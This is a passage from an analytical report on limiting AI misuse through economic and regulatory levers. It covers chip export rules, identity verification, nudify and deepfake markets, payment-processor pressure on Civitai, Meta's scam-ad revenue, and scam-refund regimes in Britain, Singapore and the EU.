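An AI company can check only its own customers. Companies that train or run models themselves need advanced chips, and many rent them from data centers. The US has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022, but until recently a Chinese company could legally use the same chips over the internet if they were in a third country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, US officials had held since 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing power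 remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those rules, closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license to sell the chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

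Data centers already providing this much power to such companies have 90 days to get a license. Separate sites count as one if they are networked to share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among connected buildings.

To follow the rule, a data center has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. A Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary in another country is still covered, but the data center may see only the subsidiary's name. It then has to trace the owners, perhaps through several companies in countries that keep poor records. The price of an account could include lawyers and shell companies, but a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars on computing can afford those.

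A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work much better for running many copies of a finished model, because the copies can operate separately.

Unlike the checks at AI companies, the rule depends mainly on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters, not on any sign of misuse. A criminal gang that rents 50 chips through a company in an unrestricted country is far below the threshold and outside the rule's purpose. To catch the gang, a data center would need an ordinary identity check and some reason to be suspicious.

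### The wrong passport

Checks based on nationality or location can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes several people who said they lost access immediately after uploading Russian passports. One said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Others said they lived in Georgia and Armenia.

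Anthropic's published policy restricts the countries where people can use Claude but doesn't mention citizenship. The company told another user by letter that its automated systems had found many signs of a violation and that staff had confirmed them, but it didn't name the violation. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them, so the passports may not have been the reason. Some people with Chinese passports said they had passed the check, although Claude is not available in China either.

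If the passports were the reason, the check used nationality as evidence of location. Many Russian citizens live abroad, and someone in Russia who borrows a foreign friend's passport would pass. A visa, a local bank card or a residence permit would be better evidence of where someone lives, but asking for these means collecting more private information.

People can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a damaged document or a name that doesn't match an old record. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, though some users can retry or appeal. It also says people who fail keep the access they already had, which makes a mistake much less harmful. A student who can't verify still has ChatGPT, though a professional security researcher might be left without a tool needed for work.

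When an identity check makes bans last, mistaken bans last too. Someone who loses an anonymous account by mistake can open another, but if the ban applies to their passport or face, they have to win an appeal. A company that introduces lasting bans therefore needs a better appeals process than one whose users can easily start again.

Collecting so many documents in one place is also dangerous, because people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Anthropic responds that a verification company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal, but doesn't copy them or use them to train models. This limits what Anthropic's own systems can leak, but thieves could still attack Persona, and users have to trust both companies.

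An identity check can also discourage people from asking sensitive questions. Someone who wants advice about an abusive husband or an illegal pregnancy may not want a company to link the conversation to their passport. A promise not to misuse the information may not reassure them, especially if a court could order the company to hand it over.

### Proving you are one person without giving your name

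A personhood credential could avoid some of these problems. It is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has received only one such credential. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks the person once. Afterwards, the person's phone can prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and it creates a different code for each website.

The website sees the same code whenever that person returns, so it can limit each person to one account and make a ban last, but it doesn't learn the person's name. Two websites can't compare codes to find out that they share a visitor, and if the system works properly, the issuer can't track people across websites either.

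Such a credential would help an AI company connect one person's requests across sessions, because they would all carry the same code. It wouldn't help the police much, because a company that discovered a serious crime could ban the person but would have no name to report. The design could allow someone to reveal the name under a court order, but that would weaken the privacy that made the credential attractive.

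People could still rent out their credentials. If enough of them would do so for $20, bulk spam that earns at most $10 per account would lose money even if the platform had no filter. A scam that earns $40 per account would still make a profit. However, each ban would use up a credential on that platform, and the price would probably rise as willing sellers became scarce.

The system would also depend on its issuers. If one office sold 100,000 credentials in the names of people who don't exist, every website that trusted that office would accept them. If several issuers worked independently, one person might collect a credential from each. A single issuer would prevent that, but anyone it refused would be unable to get a credential elsewhere. People without documents would still need another way to prove they exist, such as visiting in person or having people with credentials vouch for them.

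## What if the abuser does not want money or runs their own model?

Fees, closed bank accounts and identity checks can deter people who abuse AI for profit. They work less well on someone who wants votes, revenge or admiration. Someone who runs an AI model at home also has no account that an AI company could close.

### How much misuse is for profit?

The 191 media cases from 2023 and early 2024 that Marchal and colleagues collected give a rough baseline. Their shares count tactics, so a scam that combined a cloned voice with fake profiles appears twice. Without demonstrations by researchers, 212 entries remain:

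| Goal | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 66 | 31% |
| Selling products and services | 51 | 24% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 21% |
| Harassment | 16 | 8% |
| Everything else | 34 | 16% |

About 45% of the entries were therefore for money.

That share depends heavily on what you count. A content farm that publishes 10,000 articles counts as one case, and so does a single fake recording of a politician. Misuse for profit would probably make up most of the individual items, since Facebook removes far more spam than terrorist content, but it might not cause most of the harm. The press also likes stories about politicians, which probably inflates the top row.

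AI companies' threat reports are more recent, but they cover only selected cases, so they can't provide updated shares. They show that both kinds of misuse have continued, as the Cambodian scam network sought money and the Russian espionage group sought drone designs. A fair guess is that about half of AI misuse cases are for profit, and that these cases account for most of the volume.

### Taking away something other than money

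Marchal and colleagues note that state-backed propagandists also use content farms, which normally make their money from advertising. If advertising networks stopped paying such sites, the commercial ones might close, but a government could keep funding its own.

Expensive accounts would limit it more. With $100,000, an operation could buy a million accounts at ten cents each, the price of a British phone verification, but only about 20,000 at the Japanese price of about $5. Platforms can also take away the audience by not recommending the operation's posts, but they have to find those posts first.

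Officials who pay for propaganda also need to believe that it works. The Russian operation in Latin America, for example, used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior. If investigators can show that almost nobody saw an operation's posts, that may do more to end its funding than a ban would.

A harasser wants the victim to suffer, often in front of other people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) quotes a forum user who wanted to "leak" a fake nude into a woman's group chat because it would be "really really funny". Another user asked for pictures of a teacher to endanger her job.

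Quick removal shrinks the audience for such pictures. The Take It Down Act, which the US passed in 2025, makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them when notified. But a picture posted in a class group chat can cause harm within ten minutes. Limiting a tool to subscribers, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok in January 2026, doesn't help much either, because a few dollars will hardly deter somebody who wants to get a teacher fired.

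Defenders can remove almost none of the payoff from a weapon. Suppose a group values a working weapon at $1 million and each attempt to get help from an AI model costs $100. The break-even detection rate is then 99.99%, which no AI company can count on reaching. But break-even is the wrong target here, because a detector that caught 90% of attempts would still block those attempts and give the police a chance to find the people behind them, even if it didn't discourage the group. So defenders have to rely on detection and on restricting who can use the most dangerous capabilities.

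We can learn little about this risk from Marchal and colleagues' data. Their four entries for terrorism and extremism all involved fake personas or mass-produced content. Attempts to build a weapon could be very rare and still matter more than all the spam.

### How "nudify" services earn money

Some people make sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, for money, and others make them to harass someone. In Marchal and colleagues' data, 13 of the 22 entries for such images of adults involved making money and eight involved harassment.

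Nudify services turn an ordinary photo of someone, usually a woman, into a fake nude or a sexual video. A customer typically gets one to five free images, then buys credits or a subscription. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an image paid for with credits costs 10 to 50 cents, and a subscription costs $10 to $20 a month. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, found services that call their credits "gems" or "desires".

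The services also pay other people to find customers. An affiliate posts a link and earns a share of what people who click it spend, much as spammers did for online pharmacies. One service advertises a share of up to 40% and claims that affiliates have earned $2.6 million, a figure that Patane could not verify. If the figure is true, the affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

Patane also found about 45,000 accounts on X, most likely automated, that had posted 74,000 advertisements for one service in 11 months, or fewer than two per account. If accounts are that disposable, banning one after it posts an advertisement does little to hinder the advertiser.

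Nobody knows exactly how much the whole nudify industry earns. Lakatos, an investigative researcher working with the publication Indicator, reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand and gathered more data on them from outside services. Thred reports that Indicator estimated their earnings at about $36 million a year, or roughly $420,000 per site. This estimate is based on traffic and relies on assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much, so it could be far off. It also leaves out sales through the messaging app Telegram.

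Phone apps are a separate market. In *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for seven terms, such as "nudify" and "face swap", and tested the first ten results for each. It found that 18 of 46 Apple apps and 20 of 49 Google apps could make a woman in a photo appear nude or scantily clad. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps the project identified had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue.

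These figures include face-swap and photo-editing apps that many people use innocently, so they overstate what people spent on fake nudes. Few users seem to pay. Revenue averaged about 25 cents per download, so if each paying customer spent $10, only one download in 40 led to a sale.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue measured visits to websites. In March 2026 its researchers identified 181 sites, which had a combined average of 40 million unique visitors a month. Someone who used three sites may count three times. The researchers then used data from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, to see how people reached the ten most popular sites. Between December 2025 and February 2026, these received 161 million visits:

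| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Through unpaid search results | 25% |
| Through links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Through social media | 3.6% |
| Through display advertising | 2.7% |

Without social media links and display advertisements, the sites would still have kept about 94% of their visits, at least at first. The loss might grow over time, because some people who now go straight to a site must have first heard about it from a post or an advertisement. Removing the sites from search results would cut off four times as many visits as removing both the links and the advertisements.

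### How the sites get around payment bans

Online payment companies often prohibit this business, so the sites disguise it. According to CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*, a popular site called Clothoff sent customers' payments through shops that pretended to sell flowers or photography lessons. PayPal had banned Clothoff a year earlier and closed the fake shops' accounts when it found them, but Clothoff often opened new ones. Online pharmacies had similarly disguised drug sales as groceries.

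The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payments on 28 sites. It found options that looked like ordinary card payments but went through a cryptocurrency company, so the site received cryptocurrency. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One large site recruited people to collect customers' money through their personal Venmo and Cash App accounts, and promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

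All these intermediaries presumably take a cut, but the sites can afford it. A site that spends one cent to make an image and sells it for 30 cents could give up 95% of its revenue and still cover that cost. Higher payment fees are therefore unlikely to close such a site, though it would close if customers had no way to pay.

So far, visits have not fallen despite the pressure. Indicator found that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff's main address had nearly 2 million, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Traffic might have grown faster without the bans.

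Still, blocking payments could protect victims even from people who never pay. A teenager who uses a free trial to make a fake nude of a classmate pays nothing, so a bank has no payment to refuse. But the site offers free images only to attract buyers. If those buyers had no way to pay, the site would have little reason to keep giving images away.

### Civitai loses its card payments

The most closely reported case of pressure from payment companies over AI content involves Civitai, a popular website where people share image models. Many of these are LoRAs, small add-ons that let an existing model produce a new style, object or face. Anyone with a LoRA of an actress can generate new pictures of her, including sexual ones.

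Civitai also let users pay each other for such work. A user posted a request, called a bounty, and offered credits that cost a dollar per thousand. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. It identified 323 requests for fakes of real people, 289 of them of women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. But about 62% of all the requests on the site were for LoRAs, and someone who orders a LoRA with innocent sample pictures can use it for anything afterwards.

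Sexual requests of all kinds, most of which didn't involve real people, paid $6.00 on average, and other requests paid $5.30. All the payments together came to about $27,300. Some requesters also paid people outside the system, so the true figures are higher. Even so, $6 is very little for training a model, and many of the people who did it probably also enjoyed the work or wanted recognition.

Civitai's rules had limited effect. Civitai prohibited requests for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. The site also had a notice saying that requests involving real people must be non-sexual and noncommercial, but the notice was missing from ten of the 24 such requests that were openly sexual.

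When Civitai's payment processors began to object in 2025, the site first banned several kinds of extreme content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It demonetized content showing real people and made it harder to find, but didn't yet remove it.

This did not satisfy the card processor. On May 20, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that users would soon be unable to buy credits or memberships by card. The processor then left a day early. Civitai said it would accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week, and hoped to restore card payments the next month.

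On May 22, Civitai announced in a *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, even harmless ones. It had already learned it was losing card payments, and it said it had to make this change to continue talks with new payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so pressure from payment companies may not have been the only reason for the ban.

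Tensor.Art, a similar site, came under the same pressure. It "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Meanwhile, Civitai's users were saving copies of the banned models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how volunteers organized on the chat app Discord and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a major site for sharing AI software. They gave the files names like "LORA" or "Test model" so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. They then built a website where people could enter a model's old name or link and get the new one.

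Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies of the models that Civitai had deleted, without judging what any model was for. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a long number calculated from the file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes. Hugging Face could have compared the hashes of new uploads with those of the deleted models. However, changing a file even slightly gives it a different hash, so this would have stopped only volunteers who didn't think to alter the files.

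### What the pressure achieved

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the 5,000 on Hugging Face were about a tenth of the total. The deletions did reduce what a newcomer could easily find. The raw count probably exaggerates the loss to determined users, since the volunteers may have saved the most popular models first and people could keep copies on their own computers.

Later evidence suggests that many deleted models are still in use. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected links from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request and share sexual deepfakes. The links led to 1,451 explicit models, nearly all of them on a single archive. The sites that first published these models had deleted about 900 of them at least once, but people could still download them.

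Nobody has measured whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of deepfakes, but a study of other events that spring gives some reason to doubt that it did. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A week later, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other sites, comparing each site's deepfake section with a mix of its other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's earlier activity.

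Over the next five months, 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more posts a week than the comparison predicted. On the other two sites, deepfake sections had about 740 and 100 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking.

The cause is uncertain, though. On one site the increase began in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April. AI tools were also improving, which would have increased deepfakes but not most other pornography. Civitai's ban came in the same month, so these figures would also include its effect. But activity on all three sites would probably not have risen if losing a leading deepfake site and the largest collection of models had caused a serious shortage.

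The pressure worked on Civitai because Civitai wanted to take card payments. The same pressure could not work on the volunteers on Discord, who were giving the models away.

### Making fakes for praise

4chan's request board runs almost entirely without money. One user posts a photo and describes the fake they want, and another, whom regulars call a "wizard", makes and posts it. Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues counted 24,105 sexual deepfakes there. They estimate that 56% showed people who weren't celebrities, although the software that sorted the images got 12 of 100 test images wrong. In a sample of requests that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read, the targets were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

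The wizards mostly get thanks and admiration, and some told other users that this was why they did it. A few advertised pages on Patreon, where fans pay creators. Patreon could close those pages, but the other wizards earn nothing that anyone could withhold.

The wizards' one weakness is that there are few of them. The busiest made 780 of the 24,105 fakes, about 3%, and a small group kept the board going while most requesters lacked the skill to make their own. Catching a few wizards could therefore cut supply noticeably for a while. This will matter less as the tools get easier to use, because requesters will be able to make fakes themselves.

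### When no company runs the model

The wizards rely heavily on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Cui and colleagues ran the fakes through a commercial detector, which attributed 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan, all open-weight models.

Unlike a ChatGPT user, someone who has downloaded Wan sends nothing to the model's developer. They can switch off any filter that came with the software, because it is on their own computer. The developer can't limit how many videos they make or find out who they are.

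Wan's developers say they removed inappropriate material from its training data, but users can restore the missing ability by training the model further. For still images, a LoRA of a particular person needs as few as 20 photos. A video can require only one photo, because the model animates it directly. This helps explain why videos on 4chan were more likely than images to show people who weren't famous.

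Once an abuser has the hardware, running the model costs very little. Wan 2.1 needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive for a home user but not hard to buy. 4chan users shared a guide to cutting the time for one clip from 50 minutes to five. At that speed, a card drawing 400 watts uses about half a cent of electricity per clip and can make 288 clips a day, with no other rate limit.

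| Measure | Abuser uses a company's AI service | Abuser runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests | The company can refuse | The abuser can remove it |
| Fee or cap on use | The company sets it | Only hardware and electricity limit use |
| Identity check by the AI company | Possible | None, since there is no account |
| Removing the model from a website | The company can withdraw its own model | Existing copies keep working |
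| Refusing royalties or closing payment accounts | Possible | Possible |
| Removing posts from a platform | Possible | Possible |

The measures in the last two rows work either way because they apply after the model has produced its output. A streaming service can withhold royalties for fake plays of a song, whatever software made it. Nudify websites typically run on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, so the models' developers can't cut the sites off. But the sites still need customers' payments, which have to go through a payment company, an app store or a cryptocurrency exchange.

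A service that depends on a company's model is easier to stop. The Tech Transparency Project tested an app that used xAI's Grok to undress a woman in a photo. The app's developer told the researchers that he hadn't known Grok could do this and that he had tightened the app's moderation settings. xAI could have blocked such images for every app that used Grok. If the app had run an open-weight model, only its developer or the app stores could have acted.

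Neither approach does much about someone who runs a model at home and keeps the pictures private, because there is no payment to stop and nothing for a platform to detect. Once that person posts a picture, a platform can remove it if a classifier or the victim finds it. But Cui and colleagues found that fakes of ordinary people rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared, which means many victims may never know to complain.

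A propaganda agency with its own model and a government budget is harder to stop in some ways, because it can replace whatever it loses. But it has to publish its work where people will see it, which usually means getting accounts on platforms that can detect them, ban them and make new ones more expensive.

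## Who would have to cut the payoff, and who pays for mistakes?

A scammer who uses AI still has to find victims, and buying social media ads is a quick way to reach them. The company that sells the ads could refuse to sell to the scammer, but it would lose that income.

### What scam ads earned Meta

In late 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Reuters reported this in November 2025 from internal documents, in a series reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these ads a day.

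Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster, and the company banned only those with a likelihood of at least 95%. If the estimates are accurate, banning the advertisers who score exactly 95% removes 19 fraudsters for each honest business. By setting the threshold there, Meta in effect treated one wrongful ban as about as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. If it had thought the two mistakes equally bad, it would have banned anyone who was more likely than not to be a fraudster.

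Some caution is reasonable, since a wrongful ban could ruin a small shop that finds all its customers on Facebook. But Meta loses revenue whenever it bans an advertiser, honest or not, while the victims lose money when it misses a scam. Meta also gave large advertisers more leeway. A small one could keep advertising until Meta had flagged it at least eight times for financial fraud, while some large ones collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

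In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters who fell below the 95% threshold for a ban more to win its ad auctions. This form of payoff removal makes sense on weaker evidence than a ban, because an advertiser can still do business if Meta is wrong. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly in tests of the higher prices, so they apparently drove some scammers away.

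But a higher price can hurt an honest business more than a scammer. Suppose $100 of ads brings in $120 for a shop and $300 for a scammer, before subtracting the cost of the ads. If Meta suspects both and charges them 50% more for ads, the shop loses $30 and stops advertising, while the scammer still makes $150. Meta also earns more from each ad it still sells to suspected scammers, so if they buy 40% fewer ads at the higher price, its income from them falls by only 10%.

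Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement could cost. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not supposed to reduce the company's revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million. If scams and banned goods still brought in 10% of revenue, the limit was only about 1.5% of the income from them. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit.

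The documents about China suggest that Meta could have removed far more of these ads. Ads for scams and other banned content made up about 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Staff later found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. One employee wrote that Meta wouldn't punish the agencies behind most of this spending because "the revenue impact is too high".

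Meta disputes much of this. Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive," saying it counted many legitimate ads, but he didn't give Reuters a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit and the China team was always meant to be temporary. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

### Can lawsuits change the calculation?

Meta expected to pay up to $1 billion in fines over scam ads. But it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk, enough to cover those fines in less than two months.

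A court order to hand over the income itself would be harder to treat as a business expense, because the amount would grow with the number of scam ads. On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over these ads, after Santa Clara County in California filed a similar suit in May. The state wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads, repay consumers and pay a penalty for each violation, according to Horwitz and Paul (2026) in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

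Meta may not have to pay anything. The Consumer Federation of America is also suing the company, and *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (MediaPost, 2026) describes a dispute in that case over Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from most liability for what other people post. The law doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped create, which is probably why Rhode Island stresses Meta's own part in the ads. According to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office), Meta helped design the ads and aim them at people likely to respond.

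Regulators have been slow too. British law requires large platforms to deal with fraudulent ads, but the regulator won't enforce this until at least 2027, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

### Britain makes the banks pay

Banks also handle scammers' money, and Britain has made them responsible for much of the loss. The rules cover authorized push payment scams, in which a scammer tricks people into sending a bank transfer. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 from the refund and can refuse to refund customers who didn't take enough care. The rules don't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

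A refund takes nothing from the scammer, who keeps the money unless a bank freezes it in time. A refund rule reduces fraud only if it makes banks work harder to stop the payments, so it acts as a financial incentive for better detection.

It can make banks act on much weaker evidence than Meta did. Suppose that holding a legitimate £1,000 payment costs a bank £20 in phone calls and annoyed customers, while letting a scam through costs it £500, its half of the refund. Holding the payment is then worthwhile even if the chance of a scam is only 4%. At that level of suspicion, 24 of every 25 payments the bank holds are legitimate. A hold does much less damage than a ban, but the bank's threshold is much lower mainly because the bank pays when it misses a scam.

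The early results are fairly good. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that losses in the first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. But the five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%. This fits the theory, because the worst firms had the most to lose from the new rule. Some of them might have improved anyway, since firms with unusually bad figures one year often do better the next.

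By contrast, the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), says that this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. Someone who paid into a fake investment in early 2024 might not notice until 2025, so UK Finance would count the scam in a year when the new rule was already in force. Both figures can therefore be right, but Frontier's leaves out many slow scams, such as fake investments, that victims hadn't yet reported.

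Some of the fraud probably moved. Losses on payments to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million gain. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began before the rule.

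| Estimate by Frontier Economics | Per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses already visible | £73 million |
| Extra costs for banks and payment firms | £44–56 million |
| Net benefit | £17–29 million |
| Net benefit if slow scams fell too, but all the extra foreign fraud was displacement | Between −£4 million and £8 million |

Frontier Economics considers these figures cautious because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule.

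Victims now get back 65% of what they lose to these scams, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a figure of 88% because it leaves out claims that banks consider ineligible. Banks' total refunds have hardly changed, since they refund a larger share but total losses have fallen. Their extra costs are for preventing fraud and handling claims, and customers presumably pay some of that through fees or worse interest rates.

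Critics had warned that people who expected a refund would become careless. There is little sign of this so far, but the evidence is weak. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for customer carelessness, but they told Frontier that this exception was hard to use. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so it couldn't have made most of them less careful.

Online platforms pay nothing under the British rules, although 69% of scams start on them and those scams account for 30% of the losses. If Meta had to pay part of each refund for a scam that began with one of its ads, it would have a reason to ban advertisers even when it was less than 95% certain they were scammers.

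### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which started on December 16, 2024, makes companies pay only if they have neglected a specific duty. *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a guide from the telecoms regulator IMDA, describes the order of payment. The bank pays if it failed in one of its duties, such as notifying the customer of outgoing transfers. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, for instance by not filtering scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

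This is more predictable for companies than the British rule, but it covers much less. It applies only to phishing scams in which the scammer takes the money without the customer's permission. In the first half of 2025, victims made the transfers themselves in 79% of scam cases, according to *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (Gan, 2026). So the framework could have helped in about a fifth of cases at most.

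One of the banks' duties is to watch for accounts being emptied quickly. If more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day, the bank must block the transfers until the customer confirms them, or hold them for at least 24 hours. A bank that fails to do this must repay the victim in full, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025*. The rule also applies to people buying a home or moving their savings. Gan, who chairs Singapore's central bank, says a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate.

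Singapore recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026, 14.4% fewer than a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9% to about S$410.6 million, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). The framework probably explains little of this drop because it covers so few cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) points to several other measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams. Meanwhile, customers' fraud and scam claims against financial firms rose by 18% to 1,515 at the country's financial disputes center in its latest financial year, according to Chor's *Fraud, scam claims against S’pore financial firms rise for third year* (2026).

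The EU plans to make platforms pay as well. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments provisionally agreed on new payment rules. A bank would have to refund customers who lost money to someone pretending to be the bank, if they reported the fraud to the police. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it would have to reimburse the bank. Platforms would pay nothing for victims who lost money before anyone reported the content. The rules include a transition period, so there are no figures yet on fraud under them.

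### Creators who lose income by mistake

All these rules push companies to act on weaker evidence, and some of the people they act against have done nothing wrong. YouTube has published useful figures about one such system, Content ID, which compares videos with files from copyright owners and lets those owners collect the ad income from a video that matches. Content ID doesn't look for AI abuse, but when it makes an error, a creator loses the income from their own work, just as with mistaken demonetization.

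In the first half of 2021, YouTube counted about 722 million Content ID claims. Creators disputed 3.7 million of them and won about 60% of those disputes, or 2.2 million. That is 0.3% of all claims, but the true share of errors could be much higher, because many people don't bother to dispute a claim on a video that earns a few cents. It is probably lower than 60%, though, since people are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case.

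YouTube holds the income during a dispute if the creator objects within five days, so a creator who wins can get all of it. This is much better for the creator than turning off the ads. Suppose a video earns 70% of its income in its first week, and an appeal takes that whole week. If YouTube has turned off the ads, a creator who wins the appeal gets only the remaining 30%, because advertisers don't pay for ads that never ran.

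Since 2024 Spotify has charged distributors and labels about €10 for each song with blatantly fake plays, and some distributors pass the charge on to the musician. But someone who runs bots may also have them play strangers' songs so that the bots look like ordinary listeners. A musician could then lose royalties and owe the €10 without knowing about the bots, and would find it very hard to prove that someone else had sent them.

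### When card companies object to lawful work

A mistake by a payment company can affect thousands of people at once. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop serving online stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which runs the large game store Steam, removed some adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games and art from search while it reviewed them, including legal work unrelated to the complaint. It brought back free adult works about a week later, but paid ones took longer because itch.io needed a payment company willing to handle them.

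Mastercard responded that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. It said it allows all lawful purchases but expects merchants to prevent unlawful ones. Valve, however, said its payment processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand.

Both accounts could be true. A card network writes a vague rule, a bank interprets it cautiously, a payment processor interprets the bank's requirements cautiously, and the store removes anything that might cause trouble. None of them has to decide that a particular game is unacceptable. The game's creator has no contract with Mastercard and nowhere to appeal. If the US government had banned the same legal games, their creators could have challenged the ban under the First Amendment, which doesn't restrict private companies.

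The card companies' defense is partly reasonable. They can face lawsuits over what they help sell. In 2022 a US judge let a woman pursue claims against Visa for processing payments for a pornography company that had profited from a video of her as a child. Payment companies also can't inspect every game, and like other businesses they can usually choose their customers. But Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments in many countries, so a store selling legal games can't easily go elsewhere, just as sellers of pirated software couldn't.

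The campaign against pirated software was better targeted, though, because Microsoft's complaints identified a specific illegal sale and the account that took the money. The complaints about games led stores to remove whole categories of work. Civitai likewise deleted even harmless images of real people. Card networks could require a complaint to identify a specific unlawful item. Before cutting off payments, they could also tell the seller which rule the item broke and allow an appeal. This would be slower, so they would need an exception for urgent cases such as images of child abuse.

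### Which mistakes do the most harm?

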